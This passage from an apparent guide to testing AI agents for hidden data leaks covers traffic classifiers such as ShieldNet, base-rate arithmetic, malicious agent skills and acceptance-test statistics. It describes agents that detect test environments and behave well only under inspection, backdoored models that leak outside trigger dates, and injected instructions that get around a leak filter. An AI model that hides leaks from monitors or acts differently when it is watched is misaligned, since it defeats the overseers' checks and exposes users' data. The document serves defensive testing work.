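| Booking | Name, email address, passport number | Anything from the calendar except the travel dates |
| Remarks in a booking | A choice from a fixed list, such as a wheelchair request | Other text |

The search and the booking may go to the same host, but the passport number is necessary only for the booking. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can distinguish the two requests by their paths and then check their fields. A program can therefore enforce a limit on what the data is used for, as long as the path reliably indicates the request's purpose.

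Some rules have to check what a field contains as well as whether the tool may use it. An email tool may legitimately use the blind-copy field, so a rule that only allows or forbids the field is too crude. The rule could instead require every recipient's address to appear in the user's request or on a company-approved list. It would have to check the traffic leaving the email tool, because malicious code can add the blind copy after the harness approves the call.

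Whether a transfer was permitted can also depend on the combination of data shared. A name, an approximate location and an IP address may each be harmless to share but together identify someone. Zheng and colleagues give an example of a rule that warns the user when all three appear in the same task.

Free text remains difficult to check. A fixed list of remarks works for an airline but not for a support ticket, where someone has to describe a problem nobody anticipated. A company can ask the user to approve the text, or have a language model compare it with what the recipient needs. Both take time, and the language model will make mistakes.

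Detailed limits also need maintenance. If the airline renames a field or starts requiring a date of birth, a strict rule will block legitimate bookings. The tester should try new limits on ordinary tasks first and check that each recipient still gets the data it needs, as ToolPrivacyBench does.

A limit on purpose applies only until the data arrives. The airline could receive a passport number to issue a ticket and later use it for something else, and the agent's traffic would not show this. The company that authorises the transfer has to rely on its contract with the airline, or on signs of misuse such as unexpected messages to an email address given only to the airline.

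## How well traffic classifiers detect hidden transfers

A traffic classifier learns from recorded examples what harmful network activity looks like, then labels new traffic as harmless or malicious. It doesn't need a table of authorised transfers written for each agent, or the known values that help a search for personal data. ShieldNet, which Yuan and colleagues built for agents' tools, has nearly perfect published scores. But about 95% of the cases in its test were malicious, while almost all traffic in ordinary use is harmless.

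### Malicious code in working tools

Yuan and colleagues tested ShieldNet on 984 tools from their 109 MCP servers. For each tool, a coding agent found the code that runs when an agent calls the tool and added an attack chosen from 29 techniques in MITRE's catalogue. The altered tools looked the same to the agents calling them. One still gave the correct time in Kolkata but also read the configuration of another device on the network.

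A language model then wrote ordinary requests for each tool, and an agent carried them out while the researchers recorded the traffic. Each attack script also sent a marker, such as a ping (a short message that triggers a reply from another machine). The researchers kept a malicious example only if the agent had called the tool and the marker appeared in the recording. The finished benchmark has 19,961 combinations of server, tool and technique, including the unaltered tools.

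Six of the 29 techniques are ways of sending out stolen data, such as uploading it to cloud storage or splitting it into small pieces. The others include searching for other computers and disguising messages to an attacker. ShieldNet therefore classifies attack behaviour and does not check whether a request contains personal data or whether the recipient is allowed to have it. If `book_flight` contained an analytics library that posted the traveller's email address in an ordinary web request, the transfer would not closely match any of the 29 techniques.

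### From packets to a label

ShieldNet processes the traffic from each tool call in five steps:

1. It records the packets and, through an intercepting proxy, the decrypted web requests and responses.
2. It converts the packets into a list of events. Each event has a time, a type (such as a name lookup), the addresses and ports involved, and a few details, such as the name that the program looked up.
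3. It inserts the decrypted requests and responses into the list in order of time.
4. It writes each event as one line of text.
5. A language model reads the text and answers either "benign" or the name of one attack technique.

The model, Qwen3-0.6B, has 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which makes it small enough to run on large amounts of traffic. The researchers trained it on about 6,000 labelled examples.

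ShieldNet can also run while an agent is working, which the researchers demonstrated with Claude Code. Each time 50 new packets arrive, it examines a window of the latest 100 events, and it raises an alarm if any window looks malicious. A long session has many windows, so it has many chances of a false alarm.

The decrypted events can include the agent's conversation with a hosted model. In the Kolkata example, they include the user's question and the tool's answer, along with dozens of queries to the other device. ShieldNet identified the correct attack, but GPT-4.1 classified the example as harmless, and its explanation covered only the conversation.

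### Comparing the detectors

The study scores detectors with F1, which combines precision and recall:

precision = malicious cases flagged ÷ all cases flagged

recall = malicious cases flagged ÷ all malicious cases

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Precision, unlike recall, depends on how common malicious cases are. The detector Safe-NID flagged every harmless tool and still had an F1 of 0.974. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the malicious share of the test, m, so its F1 is 2m ÷ (1 + m). An F1 of 0.974 therefore gives m ≈ 0.95. This is consistent with the benchmark's size, since 984 unaltered tools would make up 4.9% of the 19,961 combinations.

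The last column of the table gives a rough estimate, calculated using m, of how many malicious tools each detector caught.

| Detector | What it examines | Harmless tools flagged | F1 | Malicious tools caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco MCP Scanner | The tool before use | 0.9% | 0.029 | 1.5% |
| Invariant Labs | The tool before use | 6.8% | 0.164 | 9% |
| Ramparts | The tool before use | 12.4% | 0.172 | 9% |
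| GPT-5.2 | Tool inputs and outputs | 1.3% | 0.027 | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Tool inputs and outputs | 2.2% | 0.051 | 2.6% |
| Suricata | Traffic | 0% | 0.062 | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Traffic | 26.7% | 0.838 | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | Traffic | 34.4% | 0.908 | 85% |
| Qwen3-0.6B without special training | Traffic | 94.2% | 0.884 | 83% |
| Safe-NID | Traffic | 100% | 0.974 | 100% |
| ShieldNet | Traffic | 2.2% | 0.998 | 99.7% |

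The two models caught almost no attacks when they read only tool inputs and outputs, as expected, since the malicious code leaves both unchanged. They caught most of the attacks when they read the traffic, but they also flagged many harmless tools. This is good evidence that the traffic contains information about hidden code that the tool calls lack.

The results for the scanners are less reliable than ShieldNet's own figures, which are consistent. Cisco's scanner caught about 1.5% of the malicious tools here but 86.4% of the exfiltrating tools in the MalTool study. Different attacks may explain part of this gap, and the scanner may also have read code in one study and only descriptions in the other. Ramparts has an F1 of 0.172 for the whole test but 0 for both familiar and unfamiliar servers, which is impossible if those two groups make up the whole test.

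When the researchers scored each traffic trace separately, ShieldNet had an F1 of 0.995 and flagged 0.8% of harmless traces. It flagged a higher share of harmless tools, 2.2%, because they counted a tool as malicious if any of its traces was flagged. Running a tool more times therefore makes a false alarm more likely. If errors were independent, a harmless tool with 100 traces would have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, but the errors may cluster in a few unusual tools.

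### Encryption, delay and unfamiliar attacks

Without decryption, ShieldNet flagged 89.6% of harmless tools, mostly because it misclassified their encrypted traffic as exfiltration. Its F1 fell only from 0.998 to 0.977. F1 is a poor measure of false alarms here because the test included so few harmless tools that a detector could flag nearly all of them and still score well.

Yuan and colleagues also tested a version without decryption or conversion into events. The raw packets were often too long for the model to read in full, so the researchers truncated them. This version flagged 38.6% of harmless tools and, judging by its F1 of 0.829, caught only about 72% of the malicious ones.

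ShieldNet added 21.4% to the time an agent took to complete a task. Using GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.2 to read the traffic added 32–40%, while using them to read only tool inputs and outputs added about 11%.

To test ShieldNet on unfamiliar tools, the researchers trained it without 17 categories of server, such as search and translation. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless tools from these categories and 2.0% from the categories it was trained on, and its F1 was at least 0.998 for both groups.

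They also left out three attack techniques. Only about 38% of the cases in these tests were malicious, so a high F1 was harder to achieve. ShieldNet's F1 was 0.981 for attacks that use standard encodings, 0.982 for hidden signals that trigger an action, and 0.949 for attacks that use ordinary web traffic. By the same calculation as before, it caught almost all of the first two kinds and about 94% of the web attacks. Of the three, the web attacks are most like a hidden upload from the travel agent.

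All of these scores may be too high because every malicious example contains a marker ping, and the researchers do not report removing it before classification. A model could learn to detect the ping instead of the attack, which would also raise its scores on techniques absent from its training data.

ShieldNet can't have relied only on the ping that marks the malicious traces. It started flagging harmless tools when decryption was off, which a model that detected only pings would not have done, because pings are visible without decryption. ShieldNet also usually identified the technique correctly, which a ping doesn't reveal. Deleting the ping from the malicious traces, adding similar pings to harmless ones, and rerunning the test would show how much the ping helped.

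### Precision when leaks are rare

A tester who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be correct, which is what precision measures. If a share l of traces contains a leak, and the detector has recall r and false-positive rate f, then

precision = l × r ÷ (l × r + (1 − l) × f).

The next table uses ShieldNet's false-positive rate of 0.8% per trace and assumes that it catches every leak, which is close to the recall of about 99% implied by its F1 score on the benchmark.

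| Leaks in 100,000 traces | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95,000 (roughly the benchmark's mix) | 95,000 | 40 | 99.96% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 792 | 56% |
| 100 | 100 | 799 | 11% |
| 10 | 10 | 800 | 1.2% |

The detector is the same in every row. If one trace in 1,000 contains a leak, about eight out of nine alarms are false. If one in 10,000 contains a leak, about 80 out of 81 alarms are false. At that lower rate, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each alarm would need around 135 hours to check 810 alarms and find ten leaks.

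The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's error rates without considering how rare the event is. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the argument in intrusion detection to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson. Erbacher says researchers still don't clearly understand how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

For half of all alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate can't be higher than about the share of traces that contain leaks. If one trace in 10,000 contains a leak, that limit is about 0.01%, and ShieldNet's rate is 80 times higher. The SilentCall monitor's rate of 1.73% per call would be even further above it.

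*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall for rare events, but warns that both can mislead if a test contains too many attacks. It also recommends reporting false positives relative to the number of harmless cases, so that readers can see how much work the alarms would create. Yuan and colleagues report the false-positive rate, which makes the calculation above possible.

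The true share of malicious tools is uncertain. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 agent skills from two public registries and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious. If ShieldNet worked as well on skills as it did on MCP tools, it would raise about 2,160 false alarms in a collection like this one, and about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

The count of 157 malicious skills is a minimum, because the researchers ran only the 4,287 skills that an initial scan had marked as suspicious and stopped each run after 60 seconds. They later read 413 of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed, and judged that 93% contained triggers that the test had not activated. If that rate held for all the unconfirmed suspicious skills, about 4% of the collection would be malicious. A traffic classifier would also miss these skills until something activated them.

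Their study also shows that many alarms can be false even after a first filter. Of the 4,287 suspicious skills, 762 did something suspicious when they ran, and two researchers confirmed 157 of those (21%). Most of the others were harmless tools with security-related functions, such as password managers.

With seeded data, the tester can check most alarms quickly. If ShieldNet flags a trace and the invented passport number appears in a request to the third host, she knows the number left and can check whether the transfer was allowed. She should search every trace for seeded values, whether or not ShieldNet flags it. The classifier is most useful for suspicious traffic in which the search finds no seeded values, such as a request whose content the tool has encrypted with its own key.

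### Injected attacks and real ones

A test with injected attacks predicts performance in real use only if real attacks produce similar traffic. Five of the benchmark's 29 techniques search a network for other computers, which can produce a burst of unusual connections. Liu and colleagues looked for network scanning in 157 malicious agent skills and found none. They suggest that scanning offers an attacker little advantage because a skill already runs with the user's access.

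Reported real attacks are often less noticeable. One skill told the agent to add a blind copy to emails and not mention it. Another copied a legitimate skill for making presentations almost exactly, but added three lines that made it upload the user's files. A third sent credentials to a server that it described as an analytics service. Each of these could produce only a few requests that look like normal email, backup or analytics traffic, and ShieldNet's average score over 29 techniques is weak evidence of how many such attacks it would catch.

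The comparison has limits. More than half of the 157 skills came from one publisher, who used the same template for 85 impersonated brands. Skills also run differently from MCP tools, and some attackers may well scan networks through MCP tools. Even so, a tester who wants to know whether ShieldNet would catch a leak in the travel agent should test it on quiet leaks. She can write a harmless test tool that books a flight and sends, in one ordinary request, an invented traveller's details to a server she owns, then count how often the classifier flags it.

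A classifier can also give false alarms in a new setting, because harmless traffic varies between companies. The published false alarm rate of 2.2% is based on only about 1,000 harmless tools in the benchmark, or around 22 false alarms. A company that uses a backup service or an unusual update system might get many more. It should test the classifier on its own agents' ordinary work before relying on the published rate.

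### Agents that behave differently under test

Testing realistic leaks does not help if the agent leaks only when nobody is testing it. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) compares this problem to one that malware analysts have faced for decades. Analysts run a suspicious program on an isolated machine and record what it does, but some programs look for signs of such a machine and behave harmlessly if they find any.

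An agent can draw on more clues than most programs to recognize a test, because it can interpret what it finds. It might read the names of files and running programs, check how quickly its tools respond, or notice that a request sounds artificial. In the travel test, the invented passenger might have an address that doesn't exist, and the booking site might be a test version. A tool can also detect that a test authority, not a public one, signed the airline's certificate. Capturing data before encryption removes the certificate clue but not the others.

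Aonzo and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers could tell from the internal activity of openly available models whether a prompt came from a test. These experiments do not show that the models would act differently as a result. Aonzo and colleagues treat the risk as real but say that the evidence so far comes from controlled experiments. A transfer could also go unnoticed in testing without bad intent. For example, a supplier might switch off its analytics for trial accounts, so a tester with a trial account would never see the transfer.

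Aonzo and colleagues recommend running the same tasks in several versions of the test environment and reporting the worst result. An average could hide a leak that happens in only one version. For the travel agent, the tester can vary the account type, date, location, logging and response times, and compare runs with and without the proxy.

They also recommend what they call shadow executions, in which the agent works with realistic services but the tester holds back any action that can't be undone. The travel agent could search real flights and fill in a real booking form, with a stub in place of the final purchase. If the agent contacts different hosts here than in the ordinary test, the tester has found behavior that the ordinary test missed.

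If an agent repeatedly checks the clock, lists running programs or examines its network settings while booking a flight, the tester should find out why. This behavior is not evidence of a leak, since many programs do some of it for ordinary reasons. The paper also recommends repeating tests at unpredictable times once the agent is in use, which makes it harder for the agent to behave well only during an inspection.

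### Harmful acts that send nothing

Yuan and colleagues note that ShieldNet can't detect a tool that deletes files or changes their permissions, because these acts produce no network traffic. Neither act is exfiltration, but other acts that produce no traffic can prepare for it. A tool might copy the traveller's passport number into a shared folder, and another program might send it out a week later. Traffic recorded during the booking would not include that transfer.

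An operating-system monitor can record the copy, but someone still has to recognise it as suspicious. Li and colleagues point out that the file access in the Mitiga demonstration would look normal, because a skill that helps with software tests is expected to read project files. They argue that detection needs a reference for which files a skill should read and which hosts it should contact, but skills do not declare either.

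A tester can build such a reference by recording several ordinary runs and listing the files that each tool opens. For `book_flight`, the list might contain the tool's settings and a temporary file for the ticket. If a later run also opens the browser's saved passwords, she has a reason to investigate even if nothing has left the machine. The method fails if the tool also opened the passwords in the ordinary runs, so she should check the list against what a booking needs before using it.

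### An acceptance test

A company that is deciding whether to use an agent needs a test with a clear result. The tester should write down the tasks, the permitted transfers and the conditions for passing before she starts. The report should then cover five things:

1. The number of completed runs and how much they differed in task, account, date and other conditions. Failed bookings do not count as clean runs.
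2. The results of harmless controls, such as a simple script that makes the same bookings with no agent involved, or an agent whose tools the tester wrote herself.
3. Coverage, meaning the share of connections that the monitor could read, with a list of those it couldn't.
4. The detection rate for each type of data, which she measures by planting leaks of her own. The monitor might find every plain email address but only some encoded passport numbers.
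5. The number of false alarms in the harmless controls, and the result of checking each alarm from the agent.

The planted leaks matter because the tester's own search can miss data. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a coding agent that had to upload a status report while planted instructions told it to include a secret. They judged each run by the files and requests that arrived, because a security log can record a blocked call even though the data gets out another way. One safeguard refused any request containing a complete line from a protected file, but two attacks got past it by sending the secret without the rest of its line. In a separate set of 72 runs, the researchers' scoring program missed three leaks, which they found later by decoding the data.

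In the same study, a sandbox with no network access prevented all observed harm but also interfered with harmless tasks. The agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. The sandbox would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of attacks, because that test would not have included any harmless tasks.

If the tester finds one confirmed transfer to a forbidden recipient, the agent fails, and no statistics are necessary. If she finds none, she can calculate how high the leak rate might still be. Let p be the probability of a leak in one run. The chance of seeing no leak in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

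p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 3/n.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the leak rate | Possible leaks in 10,000 bookings |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A company that makes 10,000 bookings a month might find 300 clean runs less reassuring than it expected.

The formula assumes that the monitor detects every leak. If it detects only a share d, the bound rises to about 3 ÷ (n × d). With 300 clean runs and a detection rate of 80%, the leak rate could still be as high as 1.25%. The tester has to estimate d from planted leaks. If she plants 50 and the monitor detects all 50, she can say with 95% confidence only that it detects at least 94% of leaks of that kind. If the agent hides data in a way she didn't test, d could be much lower.

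The runs also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same task often aren't. In Singh and Srinivasa's main experiments, the sandbox prevented all observed harm in one set of 14 attack runs and another of 36. If the runs were independent, the upper bounds on the failure rate would be 19% and 8%. But the researchers ran each task twice at temperature zero, which makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, and they state that the repeats are not independent samples. Counting each task once leaves 7 and 18 results and raises the bounds to 35% and 15%. These figures describe the tested tasks, which the researchers wrote themselves, and may not apply to other attacks.

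For the travel agent, 300 bookings with different routes, dates and passenger details are much better than 30 bookings repeated ten times. If the repeats added no information, the repeated bookings would give a bound of about 10% instead of 1%.

If the monitor raises no alarms in 300 harmless runs, its false-positive rate is probably below 1%. At a rate of 1%, with one leak per 1,000 runs, ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. Someone can check every alarm by hand in an acceptance test, but the false alarms could overwhelm a company that monitors 100,000 tool calls.

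The bound covers only the conditions the tester tried. A SilentCall model, for example, would leak rarely or never in runs with last year's date. The report should therefore give the version, dates, accounts and tasks next to the bound. If the supplier updates the agent, the count of clean runs restarts from zero.
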